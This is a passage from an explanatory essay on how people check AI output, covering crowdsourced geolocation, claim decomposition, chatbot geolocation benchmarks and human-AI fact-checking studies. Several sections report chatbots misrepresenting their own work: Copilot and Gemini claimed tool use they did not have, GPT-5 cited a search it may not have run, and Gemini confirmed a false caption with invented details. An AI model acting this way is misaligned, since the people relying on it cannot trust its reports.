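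The diagram therefore helped individual workers far more than the group figures suggest, raising their chance of keeping the right square from 40% to 74%. There were 60 groups for each kind of picture, so 59 kept the right square with the diagram and 47 with the photo, a difference too large to be due to chance. Giving workers both pictures did not help. They spent 72% of their time on the photo, and their groups did slightly worse than those with only the diagram, though that difference could be due to chance.

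The 74% figure assumes that the three workers make mistakes independently, which is generous. If the same awkward scene fools all three, the second and third workers add less, and each worker must have been better than 74% for the group to reach the same result. The any-yes rule also kept about half of the wrong squares, even with the diagram, so the expert still had to search roughly nine of the 16 squares. A majority vote at the same individual rates would have kept only 12% of the wrong squares, but it would have lost the right one in about one group in six. Adding workers doesn't remove this trade-off. Under the any-yes rule, five workers would almost never lose the right square, but they would keep 70% of the wrong ones.

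When people check AI output, the equivalent of answering "yes" is flagging a statement as possibly wrong. Suppose three checkers read a report with 100 statements, four of them false, and an expert reviews every statement that at least one checker flags. If the checkers did as well as Kohler's groups with a diagram, the expert would almost certainly see all four errors, along with about 49 true statements. This is useful if the expert's time is scarce, but it only cuts the expert's work by about half.

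### GroundTruth and the imperfect diagram

A member of Kohler's team drew the diagrams while looking at satellite images of the right place. A real investigator can't do that, since they are still trying to find the place. The 98.3% is therefore close to the best the method could achieve.

The same Virginia Tech laboratory later tested a system called *GroundTruth* under more realistic conditions, with 11 professional investigators and 567 crowd workers (Venkatagiri, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, 2019). The system used three shared representations, which are simplified forms of a problem that let less skilled people do part of an expert's check. The first was an aerial diagram that the expert drew from the photo in at most ten minutes, to show the crowd what to look for. The second was a grid over the satellite map, which divided up the search and recorded what people had covered. The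 third was a heatmap, which coloured each square by how many of three workers thought it might match. The expert and the crowd searched at the same time.

The search area contained the right place in ten of the sessions. The crowds removed 43% of the area on average, about as much as in the earlier experiments, but in three of the ten sessions they also ruled out the right square. If they still kept the right square 98.3% of the time, as in the earlier experiments, three or more losses in ten would happen about once in two thousand times. The harder conditions, which included larger areas, more varied scenes and the experts' own diagrams, clearly made the crowds more likely to rule out the right square. In one of the three failures, the diagram showed features that were in neither the photo nor the satellite image, and no worker marked the right square.

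One bad diagram misleads everyone who uses it, so the any-yes rule gives no protection against it. The experts knew this, and one police investigator said he would normally have spent an hour on his diagram because "crap in equals crap out". After seeing how the crowd interpreted their diagrams, all the experts said they would have drawn them differently.

Six experts chose the right square and four chose one nearby, on average three squares off. In three of those four sessions, the crowd had marked the right square as a possible match. One expert looked at it but ruled it out because the angle of the satellite image made some features seem not to fit. In the fourth session, the crowd missed the right square too. These results are encouraging for a system in which experts and crowds can catch each other's errors. However, Venkatagiri and colleagues didn't test experts working without a crowd,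 so they couldn't measure how much the crowd had helped.

The eleventh session is the most worrying for relying on quick checks. The researchers told the experts that the search area contained the place, but the area they gave the expert in this session did not. After six minutes he thought he had found it. Even a quick check depends on judgment, and people who expect a match are liable to see one. Three of the experts sometimes hid the crowd's colours while they looked, to avoid being swayed.

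### Splitting an AI claim into parts

The equivalent for AI output is to break a claim into parts and present each in a form that a less skilled checker can judge. For example, the statement that a company broke the law by discharging solvent into a river in 2021 contains at least four claims: the company discharged something, it was solvent, this happened in 2021, and a law in force at the time prohibited it. Most people could judge the first three from a quoted inspection report. The fourth may need a lawyer, who no longer has to spend time on the others.

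In an early experiment, the research non-profit Ought (2020) wrote short structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step, without the review or the other steps. Evaluators who judged only the top-level claim did no better than chance. When different people judged the separate steps, combining their verdicts made it possible to tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because someone noticed an implausible step. Ought called the analysis exploratory.

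People can have too little context, though. In Kohler's pilot studies, workers who saw only one map square did badly, so the researchers gave each worker 16. Programs can have a similar problem. In FactScore and similar fact-checking systems, a model first divides a text into "atomic" facts, the smallest statements that can be true or false alone. But *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the models checking these facts did not perform best on pieces of that size, so the right size depends on who or what is checking.

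Showing the structure of an argument may help as much as dividing it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in AI solutions to school mathematics problems. Participants detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with a diagram that showed quantities as boxes and the operations between them as lines. They also took less time with the diagram, 58 seconds per question instead of 65. The diagram doesn't account for all of the improvement, because it came with a summary of the problem and colour-coded variables. With text that had those same aids and was shown one step at a time, participants detected 80.6%.

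The diagrams in that study were also faithful to the solutions they showed. The researchers took solutions with planted errors from an existing dataset that labelled the faulty steps, and produced every format from the same solution, so each error appeared in the diagram as it did in the text. An AI that draws a diagram of its own reasoning might omit or correct the faulty step, and the checker would then approve reasoning the AI never did. An investigator avoids the equivalent problem by comparing the diagram with the photo before anybody uses it. For an AI claim, someone would have to compare the list of parts with the original sentence, which is quick, and with the evidence, which may take longer.

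Current models can split text into claims about as well as people, at least by simple measures. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, in very similar words, though this agreement doesn't show that the splits were correct. Bad splits can lead to wrong verdicts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined its own system's mistakes and found that when the system left a compound claim unsplit, it sometimes accepted the whole claim on evidence for only part of it.

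Studies disagree on whether splitting a claim into parts makes automatic fact-checking more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting took two to four times as much computation without consistently improving accuracy. *QuanTemp* (2024), which tested claims about numbers, found a clear improvement, especially for claims with conflicting evidence. It attributes the improvement to asking about each part separately, which turned up better evidence on claims that were only partly right.

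Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They took 399 complex rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 parts, and had annotators judge each part and mark the sentences in news articles that supported the judgment. Then they asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, whether each rumour was true. They scored it by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to true and false claims:

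- With the whole rumour and all the evidence, the model scored 0.56.
- With the parts, the correct verdict on each, and all the evidence repeated after every part, it scored 0.59, a gain that could be chance.
- With the parts, the correct verdicts, and only the matching sentences beside each part, it scored 0.63.
- With the matching sentences but no verdicts, it fell to 0.55.

When the model had to use its own verdicts on the parts, it scored 0.60 with matched evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. So splitting a claim helps if each part comes with its own evidence and somebody judges the parts well. Otherwise it can be worse than checking the claim whole. This is a good argument for attaching a quotation to each part of a claim instead of attaching a list of links to the whole paragraph.

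Akhter and colleagues also suggest that a system should answer "unverified" when in doubt, because a wrong verdict on a part does more damage than a missing one. Their evidence is thin. A weaker program that abstained on 35% of the parts led to a score of 0.58, close to the 0.60 from Qwen's verdicts, but its results varied widely between runs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a similarly cautious tool for people. The tool splits a model's reasoning into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, and flags a step if the sources conflict or it finds none. The user decides whether the flag is right. As with the any-yes rule, the designers accept false alarms to miss fewer errors.

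### True parts, false conclusion

Judging the parts of a rumour is a different task from combining those judgments into a verdict on the whole. In Akhter's experiment, the model had the correct verdict on every part, along with the evidence, and still often got the whole rumour wrong. Its score of 0.63 may be the experiment's most surprising result.

Statements that each pass a check can still mislead when combined, as the Minab strike shows. A Tomahawk landed beside the school, only the United States among the warring countries had Tomahawks, and the school was destroyed. A checker who received these statements separately would approve all three. Together they suggest that the missile in the video destroyed the school, but judging by the shadows in later videos, the school was probably already in ruins when that missile landed.

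Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from such cases. They took summaries of books and television episodes, divided them into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order, so that the causes appeared to change. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she then goes out with John. If the retelling puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

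Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checking program ranked a faithful summary above a misleading one, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, which checks one fact at a time, scored 50.45. The model it used, GPT-4o mini, scored 64.23 when it judged the text as a whole, and no other program did better. Newer models would probably beat 64.23, but they could not fix FactScore's method, because separating the facts removes information the method needs. Adding a check on the order of events raised the score by more than 8% over existing fact-by-fact methods.

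Order is only one kind of connection. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that readers can naturally draw a false inference from a statement that is true and even follows logically from true premises. A system that approves whatever it can derive from trusted facts will let such statements through. The position paper therefore argues that a fact-checker must also examine the inferences readers would typically draw.

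A practical remedy is to list the connection as a separate part. For Minab, the list would include "the missile in the video arrived before the school was destroyed", which a checker could test against the shadows. But somebody has to notice that the conclusion depends on this connection, and the person or AI that made the mistake is the least likely to do so. Noticing it is equivalent to drawing the diagram, and the most skilled person available should probably do it. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether a list of parts would help journalists find missing evidence or only give them more to read.

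## What happens when investigators use AI tools

Investigators already check AI claims in their daily work. They ask a chatbot where a photo was taken, or have a program sort thousands of posts, and then decide how much to trust the result. Geolocation is a convenient test of these tools because the photographer knows the correct location.

### Bellingcat's trials in 2025

In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests, giving 25 of its own holiday photos to 20 language models. The photos came from every continent, and some had no recognisable features such as signs or buildings. For comparison, Bellingcat ran the same photos through Google Lens, a reverse image search investigators commonly use. Only a few ChatGPT models did better than Google Lens, and not by much, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

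Bellingcat repeated the trial that August with 24 models, leaving out five photos because it had since published them. The Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted the results as *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. An answer scored 10 for naming the right place down to a neighbourhood or trail, and 0 for making no attempt. "I don't know" therefore scored 0, although an investigator would much prefer it to a confident mistake.

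Google AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google's search engine, came first, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which had won in June. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its slower "Thinking" mode. On five of the hardest photos, the €200-a-month Pro version was no more accurate. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Grok 3 but lower than older Gemini and GPT models.

One photo showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. In June most models identified the country, but many named Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. In August GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes named a beach in France, and only Google AI Mode found Noordwijk. Most of the models made something up during the trial, and even the best sometimes confidently named the wrong place.

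OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high when it released GPT-5, so within two months investigators lost the model that had performed best in June. Anyone who had learned how far to trust it had to learn that again for a replacement that made different mistakes.

### Where models stand in 2026

Models have improved a lot since then. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026), models had to locate 6,000 Flickr photos without metadata, web search or other tools. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, compared with 151 km for the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players. Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photos. But the players were locating Street View scenes in which they could move around, and Flickr photos may show more landmarks than a random stretch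 of road. Mythos Preview also placed only 23.7% of the photos within 1 km of the right spot, which is the figure an investigator would care about.

In October, Postma and Ramalho tested Anthropic's claim for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026). They used 52 photos that had never been online and asked each model for a single set of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km, and several models placed at least ten, about a fifth, within 1 km. That is close to Anthropic's figure, which is reassuring because Anthropic was testing its own products.

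The usual way of scoring these tests barely distinguishes between guesses within a few kilometres of the target. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its formula, but researchers have worked out that a guess *d* kilometres from the target earns about 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492) points. Improving a guess from 2,000 km away to 200 km raises its score from about 1,308 to 4,373. Improving it from 5 km to 500 m raises the score only from about 4,983 to 4,998, even though a guess 5 km away could be in a different town. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, which rewards an improvement from 5 km to 500 m as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

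*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models turn, zoom and walk around in Street View scenes. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Taking the better of two guesses raises the players' average, and the players also had a map to click on. But they had only a minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. On another task, the five best models named the right country in 22 to 24 of 27 questions, but the right street in only three to five of 11. The benchmark leaves out newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon, which might do better.

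Web search raised the scores of seven of 13 models on the finals and of only four on a second set of locations. It mainly helped models that had often declined to answer, and it hurt those that used up their steps searching. GeoGuessr's formula gives points for any guess, so a model always scores better by guessing than by declining. An investigator who chose a model by its score could end up with one that guesses too readily.

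In November, fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻, a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, tried six tools on ten photos from colleagues' phones. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) reports a median error of 0.39 km for the free version of ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-6, and 259 km for the free version of Gemini. The fact-checkers warn that with so few photos, and one attempt at each, chance may explain part of the result. Their comparison of what people and models found hard is more useful. They had rated a Los Angeles street as the easiest photo because it showed a bus stop sign and a landmark, but Gemini placed it in Japan. So a checker can't assume a model will be right when a photo looks easy.

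Accuracy also depends on where the photo was taken. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found that models tended to do better in North America and Western Europe than in regions with less data. Many of the wars and abuses that investigators work on happen in those regions with less data.

### Reasons invented after the answer

A model can name the right place and still give false reasons for it. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, to write down the clues that led to their answers. The experts wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. Models then explained their own answers for the same scenes, and a language model scored each explanation from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with an expert's.

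The best model named the right country 91% of the time, compared with 90% to 97% for the experts. But no model's explanations scored above 44. The experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with each other's, a benchmark that allows for people reaching the same answer from different clues. As a baseline, the researchers told a model the location and had it invent plausible clues without seeing the picture, which scored 18. The four small open models did not do much better, scoring between 22 and 29.

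Some explanations mentioned things that weren't in the picture. Others treated a feature found in several countries as proof of a single country, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a roadside post in Czechia for a German one. Some referred to tools the models didn't have. Gemini correctly placed another scene in Ukraine but claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to Google Maps. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that he believes the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support it. That would explain why the invented details so often fit the answer.

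Copilot produced a more extreme example in a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center, which asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of ten press photos. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. For a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot reported that it had read the metadata, run three image searches, used Bellingcat's Shadow Finder and looked up copyright records. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot it was given contained no metadata. A checker who judged the answer by the method it described would have rated it highly.

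Newer models still sometimes do this. The Paper's fact-checkers found that models claimed to have used map tools that they may not have been able to use fully. ChatGPT said after the test that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth, but only a log of its tool calls would show what it did.

### Answers that change with the question

In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, three staff members of WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, argue more broadly against relying on these tools. A chatbot's answer is hard for others to reproduce because it can change with the wording of the question, the day, the user or an unannounced model update.

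When the WITNESS team showed Gemini a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv and asked a neutral question, it identified the scene correctly. When they said they had read that the photo came from the Los Angeles fires and asked it to confirm this, it did so and added made-up supporting details. In another test, they asked Gemini to find the source of an AI-generated video of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shoplifting. It found no match, but its answer was full of irrelevant information and didn't state that the search had failed.

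The team chose which examples to publish, so the examples don't show how often such failures happen, and at least some date from October 2025. Still, the Kyiv test suggests leaving the caption out of the question, which is easy to do. An investigator who includes it may get it back with extra detail and mistake this for confirmation.

The argument about repeatability holds when an investigator cites a chatbot's answer as evidence, but not when the investigator only uses it as a lead. Investigators have always followed up tips from people they don't trust, including anonymous phone calls that nobody can repeat. If a chatbot suggests a street and the investigator matches it to satellite images, readers can repeat the matching without asking the chatbot.

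The objection is strongest for failed searches. In the Tow Center's test, GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, partly on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in reputable news outlets. The photo was genuine and widely published. A reader can't inspect a failed search the way they can inspect a street, and in this case GPT-5 may not have run a proper search.

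### Real events and synthetic pictures

AI also makes investigators' work harder by producing convincing fakes. Matching a video to a real place used to be fairly good evidence that the video was real, because few forgers could reproduce an actual street. The WITNESS team thinks fakes good enough to pass careful geolocation are not yet widespread but expects this to change. It is already easy to add or remove something in genuine footage, and the edited video can still pass geolocation because the buildings are where they should be.

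The odds calculation used earlier for copied reports shows how much this matters. Suppose a claimed event starts with odds of 1 to 10, and a convincing video is 50 times more likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. The video raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If better generators make a convincing fake ten times more likely, the same video multiplies the odds by only 5. The probability is then 33%, so an investigator who does the same work and finds the same match can no longer settle whether the event happened.

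Fake images of real events cause a different problem. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors it had recorded in AI chatbots' answers over five months. In one case, most of the models that Full Fact asked wrongly identified an AI-generated image of a real incident on a Ryanair flight as genuine. This mistake is easy to make because a search for the incident returns true reports that seem to support the image. Those reports are evidence that the incident happened, but not that anyone photographed it or that it looked like the image.

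Experts can disagree about such material too. In June 2025 Iranian state media released what appeared to be security camera footage of an Israeli strike in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Investigators found the exact street, compared the clip with other footage and called it genuine. AI detection specialists whom WITNESS contacted saw blurred patches and an explosion that affected passers-by oddly, and thought someone might have altered the clip. WITNESS regards the case as unsolved. Nobody doubts the strike, because plenty of other evidence shows it happened. The dispute would matter far more if the clip were the only evidence, or if it contained a detail that no other source showed.

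Chatbots are poor judges of these cases. They called fakes genuine in both WITNESS's and Full Fact's tests, and every model in the Tow Center's test called at least one genuine press photo AI-generated. One chatbot could give different verdicts on a downloaded photo and a screenshot of it. Google Lens, Bellingcat's point of comparison in June 2025, had a similar problem by that August. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that the AI summaries shown with Lens results had failed to identify at least ten misleading clips as misleading. Investigators who use Google Lens should open the matching pages and ignore the summary.

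### Ten thousand Russian posts

AI has been more useful for finding things to read. BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations team, wanted to know how Russian nationalist groups were organising raids on migrants, but reporting inside Russia is difficult and the groups publish far more posts than reporters could read. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes Haystack, the system the team built in response.

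Haystack divides the work among several AI agents. One fetches posts from Russian social media. Another reads each post's text and images and answers set questions about it, such as whether it refers to a raid. A third turns a reporter's question into a database query and summarises the result. A supervisor agent assigns the tasks and prompts the reporter to clarify unclear instructions. Haystack collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments.

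The team considered letting the agents plan and carry out the whole job from one instruction, but found that the models guessed less and strayed less from the subject when a reporter gave directions at every stage. The team also kept checking the assessments and rewording the questions. At first the system could give answers such as "definitely" and "probably", but limiting it to "yes", "no" and "not sure" produced more precise leads. The system eventually turned up hundreds of leads that the team might have missed, and team members checked the evidence for them by hand. Haystack also picked up euphemisms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist". Reporters who didn't know Russian checked these with colleagues who did.

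The BBC team gives no error rates, and checking the flagged posts would reveal only some of them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts describe raids, and the system finds 90% of these but also flags 4% of the other 9,500. It would flag 450 posts correctly and 380 wrongly. Reporters who read all 830 would find 450 of the 500 raid posts by reading only a twelfth of the material, but they would not know about the 50 the system missed. A reporter who counted the flags without reading the posts would overstate the number of raid posts by two-thirds.

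This matters because the team used Haystack to count as well as to find leads. It helped them find that Russkaya Obshina appeared to be the most active group on the ground. Errors that affected every group equally would not change that ranking, but it could be wrong if the system handled one group's slang better than another's. Reading a random sample of the posts it rejected from each group would be a good way to check. The investigation also drew on more than a dozen interviews and reporting in Russia, so it did not depend on the counts alone.

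### Confirming a lead without the AI

In April 2025 Higgins compared AI geolocation to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one. The job goes faster, but "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even a fairly unreliable AI can save time if its suggestions are quick to check. If checking a suggested place takes ten minutes and finding the place unaided takes five hours, an AI that is right more than one time in 30 saves time on average. The best models now get within a kilometre on about one photo in five, though the investigator still has to search that last kilometre.

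A fast assistant also gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. Suppose an AI suggests a place for each of 100 photos and is right about 25 of them. If the checker accepts all the right answers and one in 20 of the wrong ones, about four of the 29 accepted places will be wrong. The real error rate may be higher than one in 20, because a model's wrong answers often look right. Scheveningen, for example, does have a Ferris wheel. In Anthropic's test, two models mistook a Cape Town pub called the Stags Head for a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. A checker who looked only for the wheel or the pub sign would have found it at the place the model suggested.

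The evidence therefore favours letting the AI propose a lead and having a person confirm it without relying on the AI. For a photo, this means checking details the model did not mention against satellite images, rather than asking a second chatbot. Finding the right street doesn't establish that a video is genuine, so the investigator also has to look for other people's footage and for the first upload, even if a chatbot reports that no earlier copy exists. None of these trials compared investigators with and without AI help, so they can't show how much time this arrangement saves or how many errors it lets through.

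## What an AI assistant should show the person checking

Researchers have compared people checking written claims with and without an AI's help, and some also varied what the AI showed. An AI fact-checker can present its evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader, as investigators try to do, or it can give a verdict and defend it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test, of a fact-checker like the one in Bridgers's talk.

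### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The Google DeepMind team collected 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. Their AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. A program discards any report whose quotations don't match the search results word for word.

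The AI's verdict agreed with the reference label on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without the AI, were right 75.1% of the time. Five or six of them judged each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same vote, which would still be below the AI.)

People can improve on a more accurate AI if they know which of its verdicts to doubt. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted reports and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining reports with that verdict. If 20 of 33 reports had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.61. In confidence-based routing, the AI's verdict is kept when its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the other sentences. With the threshold at 0.62, people judged 280 sentences.

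The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences. On the 280 doubtful ones it was right only 60.5% of the time, or on about 169, so it must have been right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638. The unaided majority vote was right on 71.3% of the 280, or about 200. Combining the two gives:

(1,513 + 200) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

When people could see the AI's search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. That brings the total to 1,750 correct sentences, or 91.2%. Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding.

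The 0.62 threshold was chosen using the same sentences that were then scored, which slightly inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Evidence without a verdict

The team split its raters into ten groups of about 72 people to find out which kind of help worked. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's report, and one saw two reports that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 doubtful sentences.

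| Raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395 ≈ 45.

The third group shows over-reliance, which means following an assistant when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. These raters gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Under-reliance means not using an assistant when it is right. The group that saw only evidence under-relied more than the third group did, since it still misjudged a fifth of the sentences that the AI got right. But evidence was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was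 right and did no significant harm when it was wrong.

The AI's selection of quotations seems to have mattered, because raters who saw only the raw search results scored 68.7%, hardly better than those with no help. Every form of help slowed raters down, and the raw search results slowed them most. Raters over-relied on the AI's verdict to a statistically significant degree when it came with a confidence score or reasoning, but not when it was shown alone. They may have found a bare verdict easier to resist than one with apparent support.

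The harm from the full report is better established than the benefit of evidence. If evidence made no difference, an overall gain as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about 2.3% of the time. The corresponding probability for the harm is below 0.1%. The researchers also compared nine forms of help with the same baseline, so chance alone could produce at least one result as strong as the gain from evidence in up to a fifth of such experiments.

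Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. The team offered other groups of raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong, reaching 67.1% accuracy, but raters who saw the full report still did much worse than that. Among the groups offered the bonus, evidence raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

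### When a verdict is worth showing

Whether a verdict helps depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share *a* of the sentences, the rates in the table predict these accuracies:

- Evidence only: 79.3*a* + 64.0(1 − *a*)
- Full report: 86*a* + 45(1 − *a*)
- AI without people: 100*a*

People do equally well with evidence alone and with the full report when the AI is right about 74% of the time. Below that, they do better with evidence alone. Above about 76%, the AI does better without them. On these figures, the full report is the best choice only between 74% and 76%. The rates come from hard sentences and individual raters, so the exact limits will differ elsewhere, but the calculation helps explain why routing changes what an assistant should show. Routing picks out the cases where the AI is often wrong, which are also the cases where showing a verdict does the most harm.

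Some organisations want a person to decide every case, however good the AI is. If the AI is right 87.7% of the time, the same formulas give an accuracy of 81% for people who see the full report and 77% for people who see only the evidence, so the verdict would be worth showing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement. Reviewers who saw the AI's recommendations accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its mistakes.

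### Two opposed reports

Showing raters both sides, a possible remedy for over-reliance, did not make them more accurate in a study by Jain and colleagues. The raters saw the AI's best-rated report supporting "accurate" and its best-rated report supporting "inaccurate". They were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters, though the difference could be chance. Seeing both reports did not significantly reduce accuracy when the AI's usual verdict was wrong, but it also did not improve accuracy when that verdict was right.

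One possible reason is that people ignored the two reports, which together were twice as long as the next longest form of help. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for a side, so the trial is weak evidence about debate between AI systems trained for it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had got right, where people gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, which could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first answer they read and discount the second, even when the second was correct. An interface that shows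 two answers should probably at least vary their order.

### What changed with practice

In a later wave of the DeepMind experiment, raters from the same pool had become much better at the task. Without help, they were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful ones, up from 67.3%. Seeing the AI's evidence now brought no significant gain, and seeing its full report with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

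Practised raters may have learned to find the same sources themselves, leaving the assistant little to add. Some weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. The researchers didn't separate these explanations.

To get enough votes on each sentence, the team had opened the 91.3% trial to everyone who had taken part before, so some of its raters were practised. In the later wave, routing with practised raters' majority vote reached 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they had evidence. Based on the unaided figure, practice alone could account for about half of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, and perhaps more, because the later wave had fewer votes per sentence.

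Professional investigators are presumably more like the practised raters than the new ones. These results therefore give little reason to expect that an assistant of this quality would make them more accurate, and fairly good reason to hide its verdict until they have reached their own. A stronger assistant might still help by finding sources they would miss.

### A probability and no evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also tested routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, but their assistant gave people only a probability. They had GPT-4o, without internet access, estimate how likely it was that each of a set of statements written from Wikipedia pages was true. They then adjusted the estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true. Participants saw the probability, could follow a link to a Google search, and then judged the statement.

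In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. If the AI gave a statement a 90% probability, someone who simply agreed with it would be right 90% of the time. People did worse than that when the AI's probability was above 69% or below 33%, and better when it was in between. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time. So the AI should decide the statements with probabilities outside that range, and people should decide the rest.

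A second stage with new participants tested this rule against several others:

| Who decides | People see the AI's probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| AI decides when sure, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides when sure, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Routing beat both people and the AI, and it more than halved the average time people spent per statement across all statements. Once routing was in place, showing people the probability added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. When people had to decide on every statement, showing the probability did help, and a three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

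People here relied on the AI too little, which Agarwal and colleagues traced mainly to overconfidence in what people had found out themselves. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The economists estimated that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated certain to be true than on one it rated 50% likely.

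The DeepMind team found that people over-relied on the help they were given, while the economists found that people under-relied on it, most likely because the type of help differed. Reading a report with reasons can persuade someone to abandon a correct judgment, but a bare number contains no argument to persuade them. The DeepMind raters who saw only a verdict didn't significantly over-rely on it either.

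The type of help may also explain why assistance added so little to routing in the economists' experiment. People there judged only the statements the AI was unsure about, and an unsure AI's probability contains little information. A probability between 33% and 69% corresponds to odds between about 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so someone who started at even odds could at most roughly double or halve them. A quotation from a reliable source can move the odds much further, even if the AI that found it drew the wrong conclusion.

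The economists' participants also learned the right answer after every statement, which may have trained them quickly, and GPT-4o, unlike the DeepMind assistant, could not search the web. Still, the two studies had similar results among practised raters. Evidence raised the DeepMind figure from 90.3% to 90.5%, and the probability raised the economists' figure by the same 0.2 points.

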